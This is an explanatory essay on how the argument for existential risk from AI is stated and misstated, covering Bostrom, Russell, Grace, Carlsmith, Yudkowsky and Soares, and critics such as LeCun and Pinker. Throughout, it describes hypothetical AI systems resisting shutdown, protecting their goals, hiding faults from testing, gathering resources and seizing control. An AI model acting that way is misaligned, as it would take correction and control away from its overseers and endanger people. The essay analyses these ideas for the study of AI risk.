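# The core argument for AI existential risk: how proponents and critics state it, and what weakened versions do to the debate

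## What counts as misstating an argument

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems could cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Such a loss would include a world where people survived but had permanently lost any power over their own future. The discussion centres on superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, and on misalignment, a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its makers or users intended. Misalignment can be mundane. For example, a company that wants satisfied customers might train a phone system to raise its average rating, and the system might learn to cut off difficult callers before they can leave a score. The worry is about a similar mismatch in a system that people could no longer outwit or switch off.

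Very roughly, the argument goes like this. Companies may build a superintelligence. High intelligence does not by itself produce good goals (the orthogonality thesis), and developers may fail to instil the goals they want. A system with the wrong goals would have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, almost regardless of what those goals were (instrumental convergence), and humans might be unable to stop it.

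A proponent is someone who holds that AI poses a serious existential risk. Proponents may disagree about policy, and one may want a ban on further development while another runs an AI company. A critic rejects the argument, one of its premises, or the priority it gets. Many proponents are safety researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as their makers intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to spread the argument with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, present one of its starkest versions in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Machine-learning researchers disagree among themselves. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a one-sentence public statement in May 2023 that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, while Yann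 LeCun denies that superintelligent machines would have any built-in desire to preserve themselves. Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed the statement, and some newspapers suspected them of seeking publicity. Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms that AI already does, often object more to the attention that extinction gets than to any premise.

### Straw men, weak men and hollow men

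A straw man is a distorted version of an opponent's argument that a critic attacks in place of the real one. Lewiński (2020), in *Metalinguistic disagreements, underdetermination and the straw man fallacy*, gives an invented example. One diner won't go back to a restaurant because the food was bland and overpriced. Another replies that he didn't find it inedible. The first diner never called it inedible, and the reply replaces a reasonable complaint with one that is easy to dismiss. Oswald and Lewiński (2014), in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, find that every straw man involves both a misrepresentation and the aim of using it to refute the opponent.

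A critic can also misrepresent the other side while quoting it accurately. In *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, Talisse and Aikin (2006) describe critics who select a weak opponent and so misrepresent the strength of the opposition as a whole. This is now usually called the weak man. The critic takes a real but poor version of the opposing view and treats it as the best one. A reply, *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008), considers whether teachers do the same in their ordinary work. *Don’t Feed The Trolls* (2014), a conference paper on the varieties of straw man, gives an example. A supporter of local produce offers several reasons for it, including less petroleum-based fertiliser, less transport and a living for nearby farms. Her critic argues that the fuel saved on transport amounts to very little and calls the whole movement ludicrous. He may well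 be right about the fuel, but he has not answered her other reasons.

A hollow man argument attacks an invented opponent. Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, list this as the third form of the fallacy. For example, a manager who opposes flexible hours might say, "Some people seem to think that turning up for work is optional," when nobody in the office has proposed anything of the kind. The vague "some people" is the sign of a hollow man, since it names no one who could deny holding the view.

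These moves are not always fallacious. A music teacher who tells a student that her playing sounds like a tortured cat distorts the facts to make a fair point about intonation, and someone may reasonably address a bad but popular argument first to get it out of the way. According to *Don't Feed The Trolls*, the moves become fallacious when people use them to close a discussion too early and to paint the other side as not worth hearing. So a critic may spend an entire article on one silly viral post about killer robots, but the article becomes fallacious if he concludes that proponents have nothing better.

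A subtler error is to combine premises held by different members of a group. Walton's *The straw man fallacy* takes this error from the logician Augustus De Morgan, who in 1847 described people drawing one premise from some members of a party and another from others, then attributing the combined conclusion to the whole party. The conclusion may have no supporters even though each premise does. Suppose one researcher expects superintelligence within five years but thinks it will probably be harmless, while a colleague thinks it would almost certainly be lethal but does not expect it this century. A critic who says they expect an almost certainly lethal superintelligence within five years has described a position that neither holds, even though he can accurately quote one of them for each part.

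### Steelmen and unstated premises

A steelman is the strongest version of a view one disagrees with. In a 1968 textbook passage that Walton quotes, Vernon and Nissen argued that an ideology that keeps a large following for years must have some merit, and that the real issues become clear only when its opponents can state it at its strongest. The first claim seems too generous, since astrology has kept its following for a very long time, but the case for building a steelman does not depend on it, because refuting a weak version of a view does not show whether the stronger version is true.

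Strengthening an argument often means supplying an implicit premise, a step the argument needs but the speaker does not state. "The shop shuts at six, so we should leave now" depends on how long the journey takes. "It would be cleverer than us, so it could take over" depends on cleverness being enough to gain control of the physical world, which many people doubt. An honest restatement makes the missing premise explicit so that others can challenge it. It is dishonest to fill the gap with a premise the speaker would reject.

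### A test for a paraphrase

Walton reports a standard definition with three conditions: a critic attributes position Q to someone, that person actually holds a different position R, and the critic attacks Q as though the person held it. Meeting these conditions shows that the critic misattributed a position, but not whether the criticism of Q would also be a good criticism of R, which is usually the more important question in a dispute about facts. Skeptic Ink's *the use and misuse of straw men in argumentation* (2014) gives an example. A biologist cites geological evidence against a creationist who, he supposes, believes that the Earth is 4,000 years old. The creationist actually believes it is about 6,000 years old. He can correct the biologist, but this doesn't defend his view, because the same evidence also counts against 6,000 years.

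A test that takes both questions seriously, and that applies to proponents and critics alike, has three steps:

1. Name the premise that the paraphrase drops, replaces or strengthens.
2. Restate the objection so that it addresses the original argument.
3. Ask whether the restated objection still has force.

Suppose a resident tells the town council, "The old bridge might fail in a severe flood, so we should replace it." A councillor answers, "You say the bridge is about to collapse, but engineers inspected it in spring and found that it would withstand a flood twice as high as any on record." He has badly misstated her argument by turning a conditional risk into an imminent one. His objection still works against what she actually said, because the inspection covered the kind of flood she fears. Now suppose he had answered, "You say the bridge is about to collapse, but lorries crossed it all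 last week." He would have misstated her argument in the same way, but this objection fails against her actual argument, because lorries crossing in dry weather are almost no evidence of how the bridge would fare in a flood.

The debate on AI contains many misstatements and many real objections, and a single sentence can contain both. A critic might write that proponents are certain of doom by 2030, although nobody has shown that present training methods would produce a system with stable long-range goals. Most proponents could fairly reject the certainty and the date, but they would still need to answer the objection about goals. Proponents can also misstate critics. If a critic argues that past forecasts of machine intelligence give grounds for doubting the present ones, and a proponent replies that it is absurd to think AI will never improve, the proponent has treated a doubt as a denial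 and left the doubt unanswered.

The first step needs an original for comparison. Walton treats the speaker's exact words, in context, as the ultimate evidence, and they often settle whether a paraphrase has lost a qualification, for instance by changing "could" to "will" or "some experts" to "experts". But an argument that circulates among thousands of people has no single text. A critic of "the AI doom argument", like a critic of feminism or the free market, must rely on general knowledge of what such people tend to believe. Walton treats any attribution made on that basis as tentative and open to correction by the person concerned. Aikin and Casey conclude that nobody can detect a straw man without already knowing the correct version, so an onlooker who has met only the caricature can't recognize it as one. Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, disputes the common assumption that a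 straw man can deceive an audience but never its target. If she is right, some proponents may be defending a version of their argument that they picked up from its critics.

### Shortening and rewording

Every summary leaves something out, and requiring critics to repeat arguments in full would end most public discussion. A paraphrase can also change the words without changing the claim. Lewiński borrows an example from an experimental study in which Barbara says that it is crucial to support young parents better, because having a child means a lot of financial charges. He accepts, more or less, the paraphrases that a child "can be a financial weight" and that parents "are under economic pressure", though neither repeats her expression. "Financial ruin" exaggerates her premise, and "It only is about the money" turns the one reason she gave into the only reason she has. All the paraphrases,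 including the good ones, also change her conclusion from better support to a higher family allowance, which is only one form of support. That change makes no difference if the critic thinks parents need no help at all, but it is decisive if the critic would rather build nurseries.

A summary of the AI argument can leave out steps without misstating it. "Advanced AI could escape human control and kill us" omits nearly all the reasoning, but it keeps the conclusion and presents it as a possibility, and readers who want the reasons can look them up. The summary becomes a misstatement when someone attacks it for lacking a step that the full argument contains.

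Critics can have good reasons to reword an argument. Van Laar (2007), in *I Suppose You Meant to Say*, points out that a stronger formulation may be more worth discussing than the original, and that people sometimes phrase a claim more cautiously than they believe it, so a critic may have to reword it to get at what they really think. He asks the critic to present the new wording as a proposal the other person is free to reject, to avoid wording that person will obviously reject, and to be open about the kind of change, for example by not passing off a generalisation as a clarification. In conversation the other person can reject the wording immediately, but a newspaper columnist has to guess whether the person he is writing about would reject it, and people are not very good at guessing this.

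Some apparent distortions of an argument are disagreements about what a word means. Lewiński imagines a job candidate who claims to have written a number of books. The candidate is counting edited volumes and a finished manuscript, while a hostile member of the committee counts only one book. Neither is misrepresenting the other, because "book" has no single fixed meaning. The meanings of "goal" and "intelligence" are much less settled. Lewiński thinks how strict a reader should be depends on the setting. A reader can be precise and uncharitable in a criminal trial, should be precise but give some benefit of the doubt in a classroom, and can be loose and kind at the family dinner table.

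### The complaint as an escape

People can also use the charge of misrepresentation to deflect fair criticism. On the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, the philosopher Nicholas Shackel describes a motte-and-bailey doctrine, named after the medieval castle with a pleasant but exposed courtyard (the bailey) and a dank but secure tower (the motte). Its adherents make a bold claim when no one is challenging them and retreat to a modest one when criticized, which makes the critic seem to have attacked something absurd that no one believes. *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* describes this as a skill of pseudoscientists, who move between versions of a theory and may then accuse critics of misrepresenting it. In the AI debate, someone might say that extinction is the expected outcome and, when a critic disputes this, protest that he only ever asked for a small risk to be taken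 seriously. The critic has not misrepresented him, because he did make the larger claim.

Sometimes a sympathiser retreats to a more defensible claim on the speaker's behalf. *Don't Feed The Trolls* calls this the iron man and gives an example from American television. The interviewer Lesley Stahl asked the Republican politician Eric Cantor to reconcile his party's opposition to tax rises with Ronald Reagan's having raised taxes. Cantor denied that Reagan ever had. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that taxes fell overall under Reagan, a far more plausible claim, and accused Stahl of dishonesty. Her criticism was accurate, and looked unfair only when compared with a better argument that Cantor had not made. A steelman is useful for finding out what is true, but it is poor evidence of what a particular person said. A critic who answers the weak argument someone actually gave has not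 attacked a straw man.

Accusations of this sort can go back and forth indefinitely. Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* calls the motte and bailey a perfect mirror image of the weak man. One side can say its critics attacked the worst thing any of its members has said, and the critics can reply that the side defended only its safest claims. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* suggests dropping the loaded label and stating the proposition in dispute, which should make any change of subject obvious. For AI risk, that means writing out the argument's premises.

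## The argument, premise by premise

Proponents have listed the premises several times, and the lists differ, but nearly all rely on two theses that Bostrom named, orthogonality and instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends both as claims about agents in general. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal, and having a goal doesn't imply having feelings. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in this sense.

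### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, not good judgement about which ends are worth having. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The orthogonality thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on a particular island, or of calculating the decimals of pi for ever. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that making a self-driving car a better driver won't cause it to start refusing addresses that are divisible by 17.

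Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom has two replies to the common first response that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then do it. First, he cites David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, so a machine could know all about morality and not care. His second reply doesn't depend on Hume. Even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully grasped them would act on them, a machine could be superb at planning while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. To show that someone can plan well without having sensible preferences, Bostrom borrows an imaginary man from the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday,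 so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at planning to get what he prefers, such as having all his dental appointments moved to Tuesdays.

The thesis concerns only what is possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal, friendly or otherwise, would be easy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, adds a point he first heard from the philosopher David Chalmers: intelligence and good goals might still go together very often in practice, even if it is possible to have one without the other. So the thesis undermines one reason to expect a superintelligence to be kind, namely its intelligence, but it gives no reason to expect its goals to be bad, and proponents need a separate premise for that.

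### Different goals, the same means

Instrumental convergence starts from the observation that some things are useful for almost any purpose. Bostrom lists five:

- **Survival.** An agent that still exists next year can go on working towards its goal.
- **Keeping the same final goals.** If someone changes an agent's goals, it will stop working towards the ones it has now.
- **Better thinking.** An agent that reasons well is more likely to succeed.
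- **Better technology.** More efficient tools produce more of whatever the agent is after.
- **Resources.** Matter, energy and computing power are useful for nearly everything.

A system that calculates pi doesn't need to fear death to have enough reason to resist being switched off, because being switched off would mean calculating fewer digits. Modest goals don't necessarily help. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that each met the specification, as long as checking had no downside for the agent and it had no better use for the resources.

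Bostrom hedged these claims more than retellings usually do. He wrote that the five means are useful for "a wide range" of goals and situations, and that "many" intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. Each has exceptions. An agent with access to reliable experts may have little use for more intelligence, and one that needs partners to trust it may deliberately change its final goals. The case for gathering resources without limit is clearest for a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can easily turn matter into something useful. Where several agents of similar power compete, Bostrom says strategic complications may qualify the argument in important ways. He also avoids the word "drive", which Stephen Omohundro had used for the same idea, because it suggests an inner urge. His example is that most people fill out their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive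 to do so.

The danger comes from combining the two theses. An agent that valued only digits of pi might cooperate with people as long as that was the best way to get more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, it would change its behaviour at once. People might threaten it, and even if they didn't, they are made of matter it could use.

### From wanting control to having it

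None of this shows that such an agent would win. In the 2012 paper, Bostrom mentions as a special case that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage that let it shape the future to its preferences. In his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, he makes it a premise that the first superintelligence could, by being first, gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. He compares our position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on themselves. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's reasoning, Betz (2017) states the premise more plainly, writing that an early superintelligence would have the mental and physical means to take control of any resources on Earth, including people.

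This is a much bigger claim than either thesis about goals. Someone could accept everything Bostrom says about an AI's goals and still expect armies, banks and computer-security teams to contain it.

### Where the wrong goals would come from

Russell's version gives a reason to expect AI systems to have bad goals. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people specify a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that this works for board games but fails in the wider world, because nobody can write down everything people care about.

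Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, points out that when an objective mentions only *k* of a situation's *n* variables, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a council has £100 million to divide between buses (*b*) and libraries (*l*), so that *b* + *l* can't exceed 100, and it asks a system to maximise the number of bus journeys. If more money always buys more journeys, the best answer is *b* = 100 and *l* = 0. Libraries get nothing because the objective omits them and any money they received could have gone to buses, not because the system is hostile to them. A less capable system might leave libraries some money by mistake, but a more capable one will give it all to buses.

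Russell compares this with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that his food did too. The council can reject the budget, but Russell worries about a system that people can't easily overrule. In remarks published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, he attributed the danger to the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of such a system. A capable machine might take steps in advance to stop anyone from interfering with its objective.

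He thinks the standard model makes loss of control almost inevitable, but that engineers can abandon that model. They could instead build machines that are uncertain what people want and learn it from what people say and do. Under certain assumptions, such a machine provably has no incentive to resist the off switch, because a person reaching for the switch is evidence that the machine has got something wrong.

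Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, fits these ideas into a longer chain. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, drew the outline from her reading and from countless conversations with people who work on AI risk, mainly so that she could then list objections to it. It concerns superhuman systems, by which she means systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, a lower bar than superintelligence. It has three steps:

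1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed.
2. The outcomes that such systems aim for will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

Bostrom mostly takes goal-directed agents for granted, while Grace gives reasons to expect them. Companies will pay for systems that can work out for themselves how to reach a given objective. Training may also produce such systems unintentionally. And an agent with inconsistent preferences has some reason to change them. If it prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, a trader can charge it a penny for each swap until it has the fruit it started with and less money. An agent that noticed this might make its preferences more consistent, and so pursue its goals more single-mindedly.

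Her second step contains several difficulties that people often confuse. One is finding a goal that would be safe for a very powerful system to pursue. It is much easier to find a goal that is useful for a while and disastrous later, such as maximising a company's revenue. Another is instilling the chosen goal, because training might leave the system with a different one. Russell writes mainly about choosing the goal, but a developer with a perfect description of human values could still have no way to instil them in the system.

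Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is largely about that second difficulty. They describe modern AI systems as "grown, not crafted." According to an article on the book from the legal site Lawfare, the makers of a large language model arrange billions of numbers into a mathematical structure. An automatic process then adjusts the numbers repeatedly until the model's output is closer to what the developers want. No one writes the rules that the finished system follows, and inspecting the numbers doesn't reveal its goals.

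Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it did not produce people who care only about leaving descendants, and many of us use contraception. Similarly, a system that developers reward for pleasing users could come to pursue something that coincides with pleasing them during training but might not once the system has more options. Yudkowsky and Soares expect strange preferences rather than hostile ones, and expect a superintelligence to pursue them until people are extinct. A critical review, Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, condenses the book to three premises: someone will build a superintelligence, it will become powerful enough to kill everyone, and its makers will not be able to control its goals. The book's title starts with "if", so a reader who doubts the first premise could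 still agree with the title.

### Six premises and a probability

Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted a version in which each step could be disputed separately. His report concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they model the world accurately enough to represent what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

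He then gives a probability for each premise coming true by 2070, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
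| 4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.0514, which he rounds to 5%. He published this estimate in April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises. Raising the third premise from 40% to 80% would double the result to 10.3%, but many other changes would also bring it above 10%.

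Carlsmith is least confident about the third and fifth premises. On the third, he thinks it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any circumstances, but developers may only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it will meet, with people monitoring it and limits on what it can do. He also expects ordinary testing to catch many faults beforehand, unless the system hides them. On the fifth, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of humanity losing control of the planet. A system trying to take over might need chip factories that cost billions, or laboratory experiments that take months, and it would face human defenders with AI of their own.

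This form makes disagreements easier to locate. Using Carlsmith's numbers for the remaining premises, someone already convinced of the first three should put the risk at 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 25%. Someone convinced only that APS systems are coming should put it at about 8%. A reader who gave every premise 90% would get 53%, and Carlsmith's own low and high guesses gave results from about 1% to about 40%. He says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact figure.

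Multiplying a chain of probabilities also has known problems. People are often reluctant to give any single step a very high probability, so an author can shrink the answer just by adding steps. People may also fail to fully imagine what the world would be like if the earlier premises were true. And a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if one of the premises were false, for which Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two. As a check, he cut the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got roughly 5%. This is only mildly reassuring, because by then he was used to thinking in six steps and knew his earlier answer. A shorter argument can also hide how many things have to go wrong.

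Some of the premises are hard to compare with evidence as stated. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps them onto closely related claims, several of them narrower. One is that some AI systems will be aware that they are AI systems and of whether they are in training or in use.

### Possible, likely and near certain

These versions support conclusions of very different strength. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom concludes that "we cannot blithely assume" a superintelligence would share human values or leave human interests alone. This warning against complacency would hold even if the chance of disaster were small. The book goes further. In Betz's reconstruction, it concludes that explosive growth in machine intelligence is a serious possibility and that existential catastrophe is a "plausible *default* outcome" of such growth, meaning the outcome if nobody acts to prevent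 it. Grace's outline concludes that, given superhuman systems, their goals will "probably" be terrible and the future "very likely" bad. Carlsmith originally estimated a one in twenty chance that the whole chain of premises holds, and called that "disturbingly substantive".

Yudkowsky and Soares write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports that they consider loss of control easy to predict, even though much else about the future of AI is not. Similarly, a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can expect to lose without being able to predict the moves. The comparison assumes that people would be the beginner, which is part of what critics dispute. Quirk, a blogger who liked much of the book, thinks its opening implies the kind of confidence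 people have in a law of nature, but guesses in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* that Yudkowsky and Soares are not quite that sure.

These forecasts address different questions, so ranking them from calm to alarmed would be misleading. Carlsmith's 5% includes a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build the relevant systems by 2070, while Yudkowsky and Soares predict what happens if somebody does build superintelligence. A researcher could think superintelligence would kill us with 95% probability but see only a 10% chance of anyone building it by 2070. Her overall figure for that period would be 9.5%, close to Carlsmith's revised estimate, even though she would disagree with him about nearly everything that goes into it. Yudkowsky and Soares also predict that everyone will die, whereas Carlsmith's catastrophe could leave billions of people alive but permanently powerless.

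An objection can therefore defeat one version of the argument but not another. If a critic shows that there is a workable way to train safe systems, he has refuted the claim that everyone will die, but not Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith always thought that things would probably go well, and he worries partly that some companies will skip the safe method because it costs more. Similarly, Bostrom's observation that we shouldn't assume a good outcome isn't enough to justify a worldwide halt to building AI. A proponent of a halt needs to argue for a higher probability of disaster, or that even a low one is intolerable.

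### Claims that people add to the argument

Critics and journalists often attribute five further claims to proponents: that the AI would be malicious, that it would be conscious, that it is coming very soon, that it would suddenly improve itself beyond control, and that a single system would rule the world. The table shows which versions of the argument require each claim.

| Claim | Bostrom, 2012 paper | Bostrom, 2014 book | Russell | Grace's outline | Carlsmith | Yudkowsky and Soares |
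|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Consciousness | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Arrival very soon | No | No | No | No | No; the estimate runs to 2070 | No, but it assumes methods like today's |
| Sudden self-improvement | No | Yes, for its main argument | No | No; it is one of two routes | No, but it would raise the risk | No |
| One all-powerful system | Only for unlimited expansion | Yes, for its main argument | No | No | No | No, but one would be enough |

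No version of the argument requires an AI to be malicious or conscious. Carlsmith writes that an AI need not feel anything like hatred, because harming people could be useful to it if they were competing with it for power. Russell says there is no need to suppose that machines will become conscious and generate their own objectives, since the dangerous objectives would be the ones we gave them. Carlsmith acknowledges that whether an AI is conscious matters a good deal to how people ought to treat it, but that is a separate question from whether it could take control.

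Dates matter more to the estimates than to the reasoning. Russell made his case in 2022 while also writing that general-purpose AI did not seem close. Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live long enough to find out whether he was right, but he says the main arguments don't depend on any particular period.

The bottom two rows apply to some versions of the argument more than others. Bostrom's book depends on a rapid rise to superintelligence and on the first system getting far enough ahead to dominate. A critic who argues that AI will improve gradually, with many competing systems at each stage, has a real objection to the book's actual argument. The same objection is much weaker against Carlsmith. He grants that slow progress would give people more time to learn from smaller failures, but he thinks they might watch the failures get worse and still not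 fix the cause. His argument also doesn't require a single AI system to dominate. He points out that chimpanzees have lost control of their future even though no one human or institution runs the world. In Grace's third step, AI systems either destroy humanity quickly, perhaps after a cycle of self-improvement, or gradually accumulate money and influence because they are better than people at getting them.

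### Other routes to the same conclusion

Some proponents argue for existential risk without assuming that AI systems will seek power. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists the core argument first, under the name "competent non-aligned agents", followed by nine others. It gives counterarguments to all nine and, for most, names people who have spoken favourably of them. One of the nine is a general form of Bostrom's gorilla comparison: humans dominate other species because of their superior abilities, so a more able "species" of machines would dominate humans. AI Impacts replies that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles and don't seem to have dominated them. Carlsmith replies that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people will have a lot of control over how they build AI.

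Two of the arguments describe people losing control without any machine taking it from them. In the first, which AI Impacts calls "loss of control via inferiority", AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, so people hand over more of them. A firm might let software set its prices, then choose its suppliers, then plan its investments. Each step is sensible, and a manager who refused would lose business to rivals. Eventually people make so few decisions that they no longer control the future, and a future that nobody controls on their behalf will probably go badly for them. Russell similarly fears that people could grow steadily feebler as machines take over running civilisation, which he illustrates with E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*. AI Impacts objects that we already use software far better than us at particular jobs and don't seem to have lost power to it.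 People could also make AI systems compete for their business, as they do with companies.

"Loss of control via speed" is the argument that AI might make events move too fast for people to make considered choices. For example, a problem might change before a parliament had finished debating it, although AI could also speed up the debate.

Other arguments on the list don't require the AI to have the wrong goals. An AI might obey an owner who wants a future that most people would consider catastrophic. AI might also help people develop dangerous technologies, such as new weapons, and make them available to more people. Carlsmith deliberately leaves cases like these out of his 5%, so his figure covers only one kind of AI catastrophe. Competition might also push everyone into a situation that none of them wants, as nuclear rivalry did in the twentieth century. Another argument is that developers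 don't understand the inner workings of the systems they train, and that powerful machines nobody understands are likely to have some very large unwanted effects.

The last two are the least impressive as arguments about AI itself. One is that AI will have large effects and that large effects bring large risks. By that reasoning, the electricity supply would also be a threat to humanity. The other rests on expert opinion. In several groups of relevant experts, the typical estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar loss of human power is between 0.4% and 5%, but AI Impacts knows of no group that has shown it can forecast speculative events more than five years ahead.

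AI Impacts notes that several of the ten arguments describe the same events using different concepts, so adding up a probability for each would count some catastrophes more than once. A critic who shows that AI systems won't seek power still has to answer the argument about an owner who wants something terrible. Likewise, a proponent can't defend the power-seeking argument by bringing up new weapons, because the argument about weapons has different premises.

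## Paraphrases that put malice or instinct in place of goals

The most common paraphrase of the argument is that AI will turn evil or want to rule over people. Proponents mostly describe a machine that resists shutdown because shutdown would stop it from reaching some ordinary goal. Two prominent scientists, LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker, have answered the claim about evil AI instead of the argument proponents make. Both have also made a better objection, often within a few lines of the paraphrase.

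### A machine designed to be malevolent

In early 2016 LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, posted there that taking over the world would require an AI "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable". Muehlhauser (2016) answered in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* that he knew of nobody who was worried about malevolent AI. He had previously run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so he knew many of the people who were worried about AI risk.

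LeCun's phrase replaces instrumental convergence with a built-in motive. In the original argument, the harm is a side effect, as in Russell's point, which Muehlhauser quoted, about the variables an objective omits.

But Muehlhauser didn't answer the stronger half of LeCun's post. LeCun had compared a dangerous AI to a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes, no seat belts and no way to turn the engine off, and argued that building one would take many stupid mistakes at once. This objection doesn't depend on the AI being malicious, and it applies equally to a machine with a badly chosen goal.

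LeCun also suggested building a specialised AI whose only job was to destroy the malevolent one. He put the whole post between tags reading "not being really serious", and Muehlhauser ignored the suggestion because he assumed the tags referred to it. LeCun may not have been entirely joking, since he made the same suggestion in 2019 without any tags.

### Horns, elephants and orangutans

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador gave the paraphrase its best-known form in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They write that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do." They argue that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, and that AI systems had no need to develop one because they did not go through natural selection. Their examples of intelligent animals without dominance hierarchies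 are orangutans, which live largely alone, and female Asian elephants, which live in close groups without clear hierarchies. They conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

Proponents could accept nearly all of this. Zador and LeCun's claim that intelligence provides the means to a goal, not the goal itself, is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but they leave out instrumental convergence. Elephants are good evidence against the idea that intelligence leads to ambition, but proponents don't rely on that idea.

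Zador and LeCun name no proponent and take their villains from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. Some readers probably did imagine AI risk that way, and it is reasonable to tell them that a computer won't develop a lust for power just by becoming more intelligent. But Zador and LeCun also conclude that an accidental takeover is unlikely, and to support that conclusion they needed to answer Bostrom or Russell. The films are still a popular starting point. Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, begins with HAL and Skynet and describes the "humanlike drive to survival" that such machines develop.

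### Pinker's alpha males

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, writes that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." He asks whether an AI would deliberately disable its safeguards, and replies, "Why would it want to?" He means the question rhetorically, but instrumental convergence is an answer to it, because a system might disable a safeguard that was in the way of its goal. The alpha-male line spread quickly, and Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, quotes it to explain where doomsday scenarios go wrong.

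In the same essay, Pinker also considers a version of the argument without malice, in which an AI pursues one of its goals, such as acquiring energy, so cleverly that it sacrifices others, such as human safety. He replies that progress is slow enough for engineers to add precautions as they go.

Pinker develops this in *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He first attributes the fear to a "Nietzschean will to power", then discusses what he calls a newer storyline, based on King Midas. In one example, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. Pinker calls such scenarios self-refuting. He argues that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would not give it control of the universe without testing it, and that an AI clever enough to rewire brains would not misunderstand a simple instruction.

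The second reason conflicts with Pinker's own argument against the alpha males, that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". By the same reasoning, understanding what people meant is not the same as having the goal of doing it. A system could know that the engineers didn't want a flood and still have no goal that a flood would interfere with. The reason about testing is much stronger, and is essentially LeCun's point about brakes.

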